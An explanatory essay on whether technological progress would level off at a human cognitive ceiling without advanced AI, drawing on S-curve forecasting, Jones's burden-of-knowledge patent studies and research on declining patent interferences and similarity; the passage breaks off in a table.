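# Would Technological Progress Level Off at a Human Cognitive Limit if Advanced AI Were Never Built?

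## What it would mean for technology to reach a human ceiling

Some people who write about artificial intelligence think technological progress would eventually stop if humans had to do all the work. They expect the remaining problems to require more than human minds can learn, hold and coordinate, so that technology would level off at a *cognitive ceiling*. Their usual evidence is that research keeps splitting into narrower specialities, with fewer experts in each.

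As of late 2026, AI systems already do research that would otherwise need skilled people, so waiting can't settle whether technology would level off without them. The claim is now about a hypothetical world in which nobody has built such systems and nobody ever will. "Advanced AI" here means only those systems. People in that world would still have computers, the internet, universities, patent law and venture capital. They could use a program to simulate the air over a wing, but they would have to decide for themselves which wing to test next and why. Some programs are hard to classify, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is narrow but also replaces a lot of skilled laboratory work.

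### The logistic curve

People who expect a ceiling usually draw an S-shaped, or *sigmoid*, curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then flattens towards an upper limit. The standard example is the logistic curve. Write L for the level of technology, K for the limit, and r for the growth rate when the limit is still far away. Then

dL/dt = rL(1 − L/K)

While L is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When L reaches half of K, the bracket has fallen to one half and L gains the most per year. After that, the yearly gains shrink towards zero.

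Suppose technology starts at a level of 1 and doubles every ten years as long as the limit is far off (r is then about 0.069). Here is the level under a limit of 100, under a limit of 1,000, and with no limit at all:

| Year | Limit of 100 | Limit of 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 100 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

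After 30 years of data, an observer would still have almost no idea whether the limit is the low one or the high one. The limit affects the growth rate only through L/K, which is too small early on to make a detectable difference. In year 20, the growth rate is about 6.7% under the low limit and 6.9% under the high one, and no measure of the level of technology is nearly precise enough to tell them apart.

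If the data cover about half of a logistic curve and each point is uncertain by 10%, the estimated ceiling is uncertain by 20% either way, according to Theodore Modis's *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). The survey *Forecasting* (2020) notes that some forecasters trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint. Modis also found that estimates tend to be too low, because fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. Even after a correction for this, Modis's forecast of American Nobel prizewinners was 18% too low ten years later.

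So a sigmoid fitted to the history of technology is weak evidence for a ceiling, even when it seems to match the data well. Locating the limit requires identifying what causes it.

### Plateau and slowdown

A *plateau* is a state in which the level of technology approaches a finite limit and stops rising. In a *slowdown*, the growth rate falls but the level keeps rising without limit. A slowdown doesn't imply a plateau, though people often argue as if it did.

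Two hypothetical societies both start at a technology level of 100 and initially grow at 2% a year. The first adds 2 units every year, so its growth rate falls to 1% after 50 years, because 2 units is a smaller share of 200 than of 100, and to 0.5% after 150 years. In the second, the growth rate halves every 50 years. After 50 years the two look nearly identical, with growth rates of 1% and levels of 200 and about 206. After 500 years the first has reached 1,100 and is still growing, while the second has almost stopped at about 423 and will never reach 424.

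Whether technology has a limit depends on how fast its growth rate falls. The logarithm of the level of technology is the sum of all past growth rates, so the level has a limit only if that sum stays below some fixed number, however long one waits. An observer can't tell from half a century of falling growth whether it will. Real economies are harder still to judge, because the usual measure of the level is total factor productivity, the output per combined unit of labour and capital, which changes for many reasons besides invention.

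A human plateau would be more alarming than a human slowdown, because some things would stay out of reach for good without AI. In a slowdown, AI would bring forward things people would have reached anyway. The idea that a future without AI is one of permanent stagnation assumes a plateau, which is a much stronger claim.

### S-curves on top of S-curves

Technology as a whole can keep advancing after a single technology reaches its limit. Scott Alexander illustrated this with the airspeed record in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. By his account, three or four generations of engine produced the record. Propellers improved step by step until they reached their fundamental limits, then turbojets took over and did the same, and so on. Someone who fitted a sigmoid to propeller aircraft alone might have predicted the limit of propellers correctly but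 badly underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly.

Since 1930, each type of particle accelerator has raised the energy of its beams exponentially up to some ceiling, and then physicists have brought in another type. The astronomer Ekers (2010) points out in *Big and Small* that the highest energy reached by any type has also grown exponentially, rising ten-billion-fold in 60 years.

The stack of S-curves need not rise forever, though. The total grows exponentially if each new technology multiplies it by ten and takes as long as the last one. But if each adds only half as much as the one before (100 units, then 50, then 25), the total never passes 200. Modis points out that a large S-curve can also break down into a cascade of smaller ones. Someone who believes in a human ceiling can therefore accept the example of propellers and turbojets and still argue that people will eventually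 fail to find the next curve, or find only small ones.

Airspeed has levelled off in this way. In July 1976 a two-man US Air Force crew flew an SR-71 at about 3,530 km/h, which is still the record for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. Alexander attributes the plateau to the limits of ramjets and a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything better. It would be odd to conclude from it that humans could not design a faster aeroplane.

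Alexander also collects cases of the opposite mistake, such as the yearly forecasts that kept predicting solar power would level off while installations kept growing. When nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander by default expects it to last about as long again as it already has. By that rule, industrial technology would keep advancing for a couple more centuries. But the rule is meant for cases of total ignorance, and people do know something about why technology slows down.

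### Four causes of flattening

*Physical limits* are the simplest cause. For example, no engineering can send a signal faster than light. Such limits clearly constrain particular technologies, but it is less clear that they constrain technology as a whole anywhere near its present level. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) asked what could make progress level off before it radically changed the human condition. He set physical law aside because it appears to permit far more advanced forms of organisation than ours.

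Technological progress might also level off because there are *too few researchers*. If each discovery takes more work than the last, a society has to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace, and it can run out of people or of money to pay them, even if each researcher is as capable as ever.

*Weak institutions or markets* cover the airspeed case, in which people could make the advance but nobody pays for it or a regulator forbids it. A society might also decide to stop advancing its technology. Bostrom doubts that this could produce a lasting plateau, because the decision would have to hold in every country for tens of thousands of years.

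That leaves *cognitive limits*. The physicist Hossenfelder (2010) argues in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* that because the human brain is finite in speed and in the processes it can carry out, there will be problems it can't solve at all or can't solve in time. Solving a problem too late can be as bad as never solving it, if people needed the solution to maintain the conditions in which they do research. Hossenfelder adds that better brains, through evolution or design, might lift the limit.

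Individual brains surely have limits, but no individual makes modern technology alone. Over the last 20,000 years, technology went from stone blades to microprocessors, while human brains did not grow noticeably. Some people who lived before then may even have had larger brains. Technology advanced because *collective capacity* grew, meaning what a society can work out through specialisation, teams, writing, tools and institutions. A limit on what one person can learn becomes a limit on technology only if society as a whole can't get round it.

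Technology might reach a human ceiling in two ways. First, the smallest useful piece of a problem might become too much for one person to master. Specialists can divide a field between them, but each has to master a piece before adding to it, and if that takes most of a working life, little time is left for discovery. Economists call this growing amount to learn the burden of knowledge. Second, people might stop making connections between specialties. Ten specialists form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Somebody has to notice that a result in one specialty solves a problem in another, and as specialties multiply, it becomes less likely that anyone knows both.

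Both routes to a ceiling depend on the problems being hard to divide. Bostrom argued that if an advance takes many steps and people can manage each one, it will only take a long time. Progress would plateau only if the remaining problems couldn't be broken into feasible steps. His example is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, which nobody could build by trial and error or from parts tested separately. Every path forward would have to be blocked in this way, since one open path is enough for progress to continue. Bostrom thought this unlikely, but the paths he considered included machine intelligence, which the counterfactual rules out. Biotechnology and nanotechnology remain, and a defender of the ceiling has to explain why both would be blocked.

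### From Price to the complexity brake

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave the S-curve argument its classic form in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Price counted scientists, journals and papers, and found that science had doubled every ten to fifteen years for nearly three centuries, growing by five orders of magnitude. Growth by another two orders of magnitude would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Today in Science History). Exponential growth therefore had to end, and Price expected it to slow and level off along a logistic curve.

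*Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) names literature, manpower and money as the things approaching saturation, so Price's ceiling was not a cognitive one. According to a June 1963 review in The New York Review of Books, Price also estimated that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the number of all scientists, while the cost of research grows as the square of the total. To get twice as many good scientists, a country would need four times as many scientists and sixteen times the money. This is a reason to expect progress to become ruinously expensive even if the best minds had no trouble with the problems.

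Price also forecast that the bend in the curve would take about three doubling periods, however high the ceiling. This agrees with the logistic equation, in which the level takes 3.2 doubling periods to climb from a tenth of the limit to half. Price thought the leading scientific countries had begun to fall behind the old trend around 1950, which put "virtual breakdown" between 1980 and 1995, although growth in developing countries might keep the world total on it.

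The breakdown Price warned of did not appear in the volume of publications. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, fitted growth curves to four databases that together cover the seventeenth century to 2018. Publications grew by 4.1% a year overall, doubling every 17.3 years, and a single exponential fitted the combined data better than a logistic curve. The exponential also fitted better for Britain alone, which matters because Price's warning was about rich countries. For the physical and technical sciences, the logistic curve fitted slightly better than a single exponential, but a series of exponentials with different rates fitted much better than either, and the points where the rate changes coincide with events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

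This is stronger evidence against Price's timing than against a cognitive ceiling. The number of papers measures research activity, and it could keep doubling while technology leveled off if each new paper added less than the last.

Price also allowed that growth could continue past a ceiling. The same reviewer describes this as "escalation", in which conditions change and a new curve starts from the ceiling of the old one.

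In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress in understanding. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that accelerating progress would fit 20,000 years of advance, at the then-current rate, into the twenty-first century. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the structure of the brain was "getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look revealed more variation. They concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, because it would require a deep understanding of the brain, a way to copy one, or an equivalent built from scratch, and they thought the brake slowed AI research too.

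Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the arguments of Kurzweil's later book. Kurzweil argued that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, so most of the variation that Allen and Greaves pointed to must come from a modest set of rules used repeatedly. This is a good reply to the claim that the brain's complexity has no limit, but a weaker reply to the claim that people will struggle to understand it, because a short program can be very hard to figure out.

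AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* points out that Allen gave no comparable measures of how fast brain science and AI were moving or how far they had to go. Without those, he could not rule out success by a particular date, even if progress was slow and the goal was far off. The same criticism applies to the brake more generally. Allen and Greaves also did not show that the brake would stop progress rather than just slow it. The brake has been a poor forecast for AI, since by 2026 people had built systems that do research, and they had done so without first working out how the brain does it.

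### How to tell a cognitive ceiling from the alternatives

A flat line on a graph is compatible with all four causes. Hossenfelder goes further and argues that a lack of progress, however long, can never show that a limit is fundamental, because the missing piece may turn up next year. What separates the causes is how progress responds when something changes:

| Cause of the flattening | Add more researchers | Improve funding and incentives | Bring in a more capable mind |
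|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Too few researchers | Progress resumes | Helps if it draws people into research | Helps, by doing the work of many people |
| Weak institutions or markets | Little effect | Progress resumes | Little effect |
| Cognitive limits | Little effect | Little effect | Progress resumes |

The last column is the most informative, and until recently nobody could fill it in. In some fields, including Go and mathematics, machines have now surpassed the best people while the rules and the available facts stayed the same, which rules out a physical limit at the human level. A shortage of researchers could still explain the difference, because an AI system can run as thousands of copies at high speed and may succeed through the sheer quantity of work. The evidence for a cognitive limit is better where many able people had already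 tried for a long time with strong incentives to succeed, and where the machine's answer depends on an idea they had missed rather than a search they had no time for. It would be stronger still if people could not understand the answer even after seeing it. If they can understand it, they may well have found it on their own eventually.

Specialisation, the evidence that people cite most, is harder to interpret. We would expect narrower experts and larger teams in a society approaching its collective limit, but also in one that is coping well by dividing up a growing body of knowledge. To tell these apart, we need to know whether adding specialists still produces progress, whether ideas still spread between fields, and whether the level of technology is approaching some fixed value or just rising more slowly than before.

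## American inventors since 1975: longer training, narrower expertise, larger teams

Everyone is born knowing nothing and learns at a limited speed, so people can't hand over their knowledge as quickly as they can sell a machine. The economist Benjamin Jones built a theory of invention on this fact in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) and compared the theory with the records of two million American patents.

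In the theory, each discovery adds to what the next generation has to learn before it can contribute. Unless older material drops out of the curriculum, the frontier takes longer to reach. A would-be inventor can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower part of the field. Narrow specialists reach the frontier sooner, but they can't do every part of an invention alone, so they need a team.

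In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones writes the trade-off as

E = b × D

where E is the time spent in training, b is the breadth of expertise and D is the distance to the frontier. If D doubles, people can train for twice as long, settle for half the breadth, or do some of each. Nobody can measure D directly, but the equation gives a way to infer it. If people train 10% longer and still come out 10% narrower, D must have risen by about 22% (1.1 divided by 0.9).

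This is better evidence than specialisation alone, which could just mean that bigger markets reward narrower skills. But it isn't conclusive. If universities wasted more of their students' time while markets rewarded specialists, E would rise and b would fall with no change in D.

### What Jones found in the patents

The data cover every ordinary patent the United States granted from 1963 to 1999. For the 2.1 million patents from 1975 onwards, they include the inventors' names and the earlier patents each cites. They don't include the inventors' ages, so Jones looked up inventors by name and postcode on a website of public birth records and got a unique match for about 56,000.

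The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, an increase of 35%. Team size rose in all 36 technological fields and among corporate, government and independent patent owners. But larger teams can have other causes. According to *Inventing modern invention* (2024), teams of engineers began rapidly replacing individual craftsmen in the early 1920s, as industrial research laboratories spread. That was partly a change in how companies organised research, and it began half a century before Jones's data.

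The age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. This figure comes from a much smaller group, the 6,541 inventors who first appeared in the records between 1985 and 1999 at ages 25 to 35. Jones left out older newcomers because many might have patented before 1975. The trend in the average is clear, but the year of the patent explains less than 1% of the variation in age among these inventors.

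To measure specialisation, Jones divided patents into 414 fields and checked how often an inventor's next patent was in a different one. He counted only inventors working alone, because a specialist in a team can follow colleagues into a new field without learning it. They switched fields about 54% of the time on average, and the rate fell by roughly three percentage points per decade, or 6% of its average level. An inventor who patented in 1995 had less time to produce a second patent before the records ended than one who patented in 1975, and inventors switch less after short gaps, so this difference could have produced a decline. But the rate still fell when Jones compared only patents that an inventor had applied for within three years of each other.

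So over these years American inventors started later and also ranged less widely, which is the combination that points to a rising D.

### Why toy inventors start as late as drug inventors

If a growing frontier delays inventors, people in deep fields ought to start later than people in shallow ones. They hardly do. These are some of Jones's averages, with ages for inventors who first patented between 23 and 33:

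| Field | Age at first patent | Inventors per patent | Solo inventors switching field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 29.9 | 2.91 | 25% |
| Organic compounds | 29.4 | 2.57 | 32% |
| Semiconductor devices | 29.3 | 2.25 | 34% |
| Nuclear and X-rays | 29.5 | 2.08 | 50% |
| Furniture and house fixtures | 29.1 | 1.42 | 50% |
| Amusement devices | 29.5 | 1.41 | 37% |

The age limits reduce the differences between the averages, because they exclude anyone who started at 40. But Jones got the same result with other age ranges and with a more direct measure of depth, which counts all the patents that a patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventors whose patents built on more earlier work had larger teams and switched fields less. However, they started at most a tenth of a year later for each standard deviation increase in depth.

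Jones's explanation is that people choose their field. Suppose drug research takes much more learning than toy design and pays no better. Newcomers will choose toys until toy designers are so numerous that they keep duplicating one another's ideas, while the few drug researchers have plenty of unexplored ideas to themselves. Newcomers stop favoring one field only when lifetime incomes in both are equal. In the model, the best amount to spend on education is a fixed share of lifetime income, so equal incomes imply equal education.

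People in deeper fields then have narrower expertise rather than longer training. If drugs are four times as deep as toys and everyone gets the same education, a drug researcher can master only a quarter as much of the field as a toy designer can. If one toy designer could cover everything an invention needs, a drug invention would take a team of four.

Over time, incomes rise in every field together, and the same share of a larger income buys more education. In this model, people would study more as they got richer even if D stayed constant, so a later start is not by itself a sign of the burden. Studying more and still becoming more specialized is the sign, because that happens only if the frontier moves away faster than education grows.

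### Later starts among great inventors

The delay extends beyond ordinary patents to major achievements. Jones collected the ages at which Nobel prizewinners did their prizewinning work and at which 286 inventors listed in almanacs of technology made their major inventions. In both groups, the average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

Part of that rise came from an ageing population, since a country with more fifty-year-olds will get more of its inventions from them. Jones used American census data to separate this effect from changes in what people achieve at each age. He estimated that great American innovators typically began their active careers at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. The later innovators did not make up for the lost years by doing more after middle age.

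Jones used the world wars to test whether training causes the delay. Future prizewinners who were between their first and final degrees when either war broke out finished their doctorates about two years late. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great achievements two to three years late, though Jones found little such effect for the First. People seem to have to make up interrupted training before they can do their best work.

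Physics is the exception that makes the theory more convincing. In the early twentieth century, the ages at which physicists earned their doctorates and made their great achievements both fell, reaching their lowest point in the late 1920s as quantum mechanics became established. Older theory could not explain a new and limited set of puzzles, so young physicists had less to learn before they could contribute. Jones did not find this dip in other fields.

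Jones estimates that the later start cut the lifetime potential of a great innovator by 30% over the century. Over the same period, the average research worker's contribution to productivity growth fell by about 70%. The later start explains less of that fall than the "nearly half" Jones attributes to it, because the effects multiply. A 30% cut leaves 70% of the original contribution, and going from 70% to 30% takes a further cut of 57%. Most of the decline needs another explanation, such as narrower expertise, more duplication or harder problems.

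### How long until training uses up a whole career?

If inventors worked from age 30 to 65 and the starting age kept rising by 0.66 years per decade, the 35-year career would disappear after 35/0.66 = 53 decades, or about 530 years. At the great innovators' rate of eight years per century, it would disappear in about 440. After 265 years at the slower rate, each inventor would have half as long to invent, so society would need twice as many inventors to get the same total number of working years. Their numbers would have to grow by only about 0.26% a year to double in that time, but in the last few decades before the career disappeared, no realistic number would be enough.

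This estimate only illustrates the scale and is not a forecast. The trend comes from fifteen years of data, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 415 to 745 years. The average covers only ages 25 to 35, so it leaves out anyone delayed past 35. The true delay could therefore be growing faster, but people could also retire later.

Inventors can also handle part of the burden by narrowing their expertise. If they can keep doing so and teams can keep growing, training need not take up their whole careers. If teams keep adding as many members per decade as they did between 1975 and 1999, the average patent will have about 16 inventors in 530 years. If teams instead keep growing by the same percentage, it will have more than 1,600. Teams of 16 are ordinary in many laboratories today, but teams of 1,600 would be a very different way to invent things, and we can't tell from the data which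 projection is better.

### When the burden slows growth and when it stops it

In Jones's model, a researcher's output depends on existing technology, on how many others work on the same things, and on the researcher's own breadth. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the combined output of all researchers grows at that rate too. In simplified notation, this gives

g = n(1 − s) / (1 − c + B)

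Here g is the growth rate of technology and n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. When the number of researchers rises by 1%, duplication lowers each researcher's output by s%. When technology rises by 1%, better tools and ideas raise each researcher's output by c%, while narrower expertise lowers it by B%. If people are running out of easy discoveries, c is negative.

To see what B does, set both s and c to 0.5:

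| Drag from narrowing (B) | Growth if researchers increase by 2% a year | Path of technology if their number stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% a year | Rises with the square of time |
| 0.5 | 1% a year | Rises by the same amount every year |
| 1.5 | 0.5% a year | Rises with the square root of time |

In the bottom right case, progress is very slow because the level of technology doubles only when the elapsed time quadruples, but technology still has no upper limit. No finite value of B produces a plateau in this model as long as the number of researchers doesn't shrink. The best-known theorist of the burden of knowledge describes it as causing a slowdown.

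Growth could also avoid the slowdown. If c exceeds B by at least 1, technology keeps growing at a steady or rising rate even without more researchers. Jones doubts that this describes the twentieth century, when research grew rapidly and productivity growth stayed flat, but it remains possible in future. A scientific revolution could simplify what people must learn, as in physics, and schools could teach faster, although Jones expects teaching to reach physiological limits.

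The model rules out a halt partly because of three assumptions that favor specialists: teams cost nothing to form or run, expertise can keep getting narrower forever, and people pay for education in money instead of years. Someone who believes in a ceiling can reject any of these. For example, if problems have a smallest useful piece, b can't fall below that size. Once b reaches it, every further increase in D has to lengthen training, until no time is left for a career.

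Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, built models in which progress halts. In the simplest one, each generation copies the most skilled member of the last. Copying loses some skill, and the loss grows with the amount to be copied. Lucky errors occasionally improve on the original, and a larger population produces more of them. Skill reaches a ceiling when the typical loss equals the typical gain. This ceiling depends on the logarithm of the population, so going from a million people to a billion raises it by only about 48%. In the model in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, a larger population doesn't raise the ceiling at all.

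In Mesoudi's more detailed model, each person has a fixed amount of effort and must learn a sequence of ideas in order. The closest real case is mathematics. British pupils learn arithmetic at 5 to 7, algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus at 16 to 18, in the order in which people discovered them, and even master's students learn nothing that dates from after about 1900. But everyone in the model has to learn the whole sequence from the start and cannot divide it with others. This lack of division of labour produces a ceiling that is absent from Jones's model, which assumes that coordinating a team takes no effort. Which model is closer to the truth depends largely on how hard it is to coordinate each additional specialist, and neither model measures that.

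### Using tools without understanding them

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about the economics of progress, objects that people don't have to learn most of the knowledge they build on. A software entrepreneur relies on a century of work in computing theory, chip-making and networking, but can buy a laptop instead of learning it. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. In these cases specialisation lets people trade for the results of other people's knowledge, which Tabarrok thinks speeds up invention.

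In the equation, a good tool cuts D for everyone who uses it. This is a strong objection to any argument that relies only on how much humanity now knows. The microprocessor, which Jones uses as an example of the burden, is a good test of this objection. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. According to Michael Malone's history, "probably only one person in the world", Federico Faggin, knew how to do the next step.

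No tool removed the burden of knowledge for the people who made the microprocessor. They needed three specialists, and the project might have stalled without one of them. Tabarrok is right about the people who used it, since millions of programmers have written software for such chips without knowing anything that Faggin knew. Tools let people build on a layer of technology without understanding it, but anyone who wants to improve that layer still has to learn how it works. Chip design could therefore reach a ceiling while software kept advancing, at least until the software needed better chips.

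The patent data also reflect any help that inventors got from better tools. Inventors in 1999 had far better computers and instruments than inventors in 1975, yet they started later and switched fields less. So tools did not cancel the burden over that period, although it might have grown faster without them.

Another explanation for these trends, from Tabarrok, is that academic institutions have decayed. Cautious funders and more and more hurdles could keep young scientists waiting and discourage everyone from changing fields. That may well be true of universities, but it explains the patent data less well, because most patents belong to companies and Jones found the same trends there. The inventors whose ages he could find had also worked independently at some point, because he needed their postcodes to find their ages, and the patent office recorded postcodes only for people who had not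 yet signed over their rights.

### What specialising does to an inventor's career

Expertise can go out of date, whereas the inventors in Jones's model choose theirs once and it stays useful for life. Bisset (2026), in *Specialisation and the Career Outcomes of Inventors*, followed highly prolific inventors through their careers and found that the more specialised ones were less likely to contribute to a top-cited invention in the rest of their careers. Bisset suggests that specialists are more exposed when a body of knowledge becomes obsolete late in a career, because they have less other knowledge to fall back on.

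If that is right, specialisation has a drawback that the simple trade-off misses, since a specialist may have to train twice. Bisset calls the evidence suggestive, and even after allowing for which inventors specialise in which fields, the inventors may differ in ways the data don't capture. The result may also not hold everywhere. De Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner, in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, found that biomedical scientists benefit from specialising. And if obsolescence were cutting more and more careers short, great innovators should have become less productive in later life over the twentieth century, but Jones did not find that they had.

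## Two centuries of patents: fewer people on each problem

Experts can become narrower without becoming scarcer. If a field splits in two while its workforce doubles, each half has as many people as the whole field had before. Technology could reach a ceiling this way only if specialities multiplied faster than researchers, leaving fewer and fewer people who understood each problem. Jones followed individual inventors, whose records don't show how many other people were working on the same problem.

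The US Patent Office kept a record that comes closer. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, even if somebody else had filed first. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for the telephone on 14 February 1876. When two parties claimed the same invention like this, the office could open a proceeding called an *interference* to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, pieced together how often this happened:

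| Period | Interferences per year | Share of patents issued |
|---|---|---|
| 1864–1901 | about 500 | 2.71% |
| 1950–1962 | 640 | 1.43% |
| 1980–1994 | 237 | 0.30% |
| 1998–2014 | 76 | 0.05% |

The share fell by more than 98%. The yearly number also fell by almost 90% after the 1950s, even though patenting roughly tripled. If the growing number of inventors had kept to the same range of problems, they should have arrived at the same inventions more often.

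Some of the decline may have legal rather than technological causes. According to the abstract in Legal History Blog's *Lamoreaux and Eisenberg on Patents and Separation of Powers* (2026), inventors used interferences to hold up their rivals' patents, and the Patent Office spent decades trying to stop them. Lawyers may also have learned to word claims so that they don't overlap. Ganguli and colleagues reply that such reforms were few and sudden, whereas the decline was smooth. But their series has no data for most of the first half of the twentieth century or for 1963 to 1979, and much of the decline happened in those gaps. Their stronger reply is that the true rate must have fallen unless nearly all the old cases were false alarms or the office now misses dozens of duplicates for each one it catches.

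Inventors may also avoid duplicating each other's work because they can look up what others have done. In 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reports that this caused a 5–15% drop in later applications that overlapped with pending ones. This effect is small compared with a 98% decline, though it reflects only one reform.

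Duplicate discovery in science shows no comparable decline. From a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, Clancy estimates that another researcher reached the result first on about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, two teams independently worked out the structures of 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. The two figures come from different fields and methods, so they could hide a moderate change but are unlikely to hide a collapse. People still work on the same problems when the reward is obvious. *The prevalence of patent interferences in gene technology* gives an average of four interferences per 10,000 patent applications for 1998–2002, with far higher rates in gene discovery and biotechnology.

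Even at the scientists' rate, most ideas have few backup discoverers. If someone drops a project and each year there is a 2–3% chance that somebody else publishes the result, Clancy calculates a 54–67% chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Cold War ended, Soviet researchers turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems. So an idea can remain unknown in one country for decades without being too hard for people to find.

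### Two ways to compare eleven million patents

Interferences only reveal inventions that are practically identical. To find out whether inventors were also working on increasingly different things in general, Ganguli and colleagues compared the claims (the legal statements of what each patent covers) in over 11 million US patents from 1836 to 2023. For each year, they calculated the average similarity between pairs of patents issued that year.

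The result depends on the method used to compare the texts. TF-IDF, a traditional method, compares texts by their shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. By this measure, patents became more similar by about 1.5 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of similarity within a single year. GTE, a neural language model, represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. By this measure, patents became less similar by about the same amount.

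The economists used three tests to choose between the methods: picking out 322 pairs of applications that had gone to an interference from among 96,580 pairs, matching people's judgements about which old patents were more alike, and predicting which patents the office had put in the same category. TF-IDF came last on all three. GTE came close to the best score on the interferences and best matched people's judgements about patents from 1850 to 1975, which matters a lot for a trend that starts in 1836.

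None of the tests rewarded a method for showing a decline, and two other neural models also show patents becoming less similar over the twentieth century. This makes it less suspicious that the economists preferred a method that shows the decline their theory predicts. Ganguli and colleagues attribute the failure of TF-IDF to the fact that it can't match a nineteenth-century "velocipede" with a modern "bicycle". But this can't be why TF-IDF shows rising similarity, since the trend compares only patents from the same year. A more likely reason is that patents from the same period share a lot of wording, which TF-IDF counts as shared content.

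The trend is still open to doubt, because a method can rank pairs of patents well even if the same score means different things in 1850 and 2000. The interference records help because they show a decline without relying on a language model.

Similarity stopped falling around 1999 and then partly recovered. The economists attribute this to companies that file many similar patents. When they sampled only one patent per owner each year, the recovery shrank. The long decline also appears within individual technology classes, so new industries alone don't explain it.

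However, average similarity doesn't measure how many people work on each problem. The office issued about 500 patents a year in the 1840s and about 350,000 a year in the 2020s. The 2% of a year's patents most similar to a given patent would have numbered 10 in the 1840s and 7,000 in the 2020s. Even if those 7,000 are less similar to it than the 10 were, a modern inventor could easily have more people working on closely related problems. The patent texts are good evidence that inventors cover a wider range of problems, but not that fewer people understand each one.

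### Inventors on a circle

To explain why inventors would move apart, Ganguli and colleagues model all possible inventions as points on a circle. Inventors choose positions on it, with an equal gap d between neighbours. Firms that could use the inventions are spread evenly around the circle, and each buys a licence from one inventor. The firm must adapt the invention to its own needs, which costs τ per unit of distance from the inventor.

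Each inventor pays a fixed entry cost f for the training, equipment and team needed to reach the frontier. The burden of knowledge enters the model through f. The inventor then chooses a licence price p and an improvement of size q, which costs ½γq². A higher γ makes improvements more expensive.

An inventor who raises the price by one unit earns one unit more from each remaining customer, and a territory of width d holds d customers. But customers at the edges switch to the neighbours, which shrinks the territory by 1/τ and loses p/τ in income. The gain and the loss balance when

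p = τd

Increasing q by one unit widens the territory by 1/τ. The extra customers are worth p/τ, which equals d, while the extra unit costs γq. The inventor therefore stops at

q = d/γ

So the inventor earns τd from each of d customers, or τd² in total, and spends ½γ(d/γ)² = d²/(2γ) on the improvement. New inventors keep entering until there is no profit left:

τd² − d²/(2γ) − f = 0

Solving for the gap gives

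d = √( f / (τ − 1/(2γ)) )

This works only if τγ is greater than ½. Otherwise a wider territory would never earn enough to pay for the larger improvement that goes with it.

Because the entry cost f is under a square root, quadrupling it doubles the gap d. If τ and γ are both 1, the formula becomes d = √(2f). On a circle of length 120, an entry cost of 2 then gives a gap of 2 and room for 60 inventors, while an entry cost of 8 gives a gap of 4 and room for only 30.

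In the full model, the circle also grows as people discover new things to work on, and in the main version the entry cost grows in proportion. If the circle grows from 120 to 480 and the entry cost from 2 to 8, the gap doubles to 4. The circle then has room for 120 inventors, twice as many as before, but they are spread half as densely.

Inventors in the model learn from their neighbours without paying for it, which economists call a *knowledge spillover*. Spillovers weaken as the gap widens and eventually reach zero. The circle then keeps growing at a constant rate, so the model produces a slowdown but no plateau.

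The model assumes that plenty of people will become inventors whenever there is a profit to make, so it could hardly produce a shortage of experts. It also allows one inventor to maintain a position alone, with no colleagues to check the work or train a successor. Inventors in the model stand apart because it is profitable, not because nobody else could understand their work. The patent data give this some support, since patents with less similar neighbours tended to have more inventors and to add more to their owners' stock-market value, although the results for citations were mixed.

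### What the 40% consists of

*Research productivity* is the growth rate of total factor productivity divided by the amount of research. In the United States it fell by about 5.6% a year between 1948 and 2015. Ganguli and colleagues attribute 42% of this to "spatial forces", meaning where inventors stand relative to one another. Here is how they divide the 5.6%:

| Cause | Percentage points per year | Counted as spatial? |
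|---|---|---|
| More inventors, covering more ground | 1.33 | Yes |
| Larger improvements to serve wider territories | 0.92 | Yes |
| A growing drag on productivity from wider gaps | 0.11 | Yes |
| Each further improvement costs more than the last | 0.92 | No |
| Burden of knowledge | 0.83 | No |
| Other reasons for slower productivity growth | 1.49 | No |

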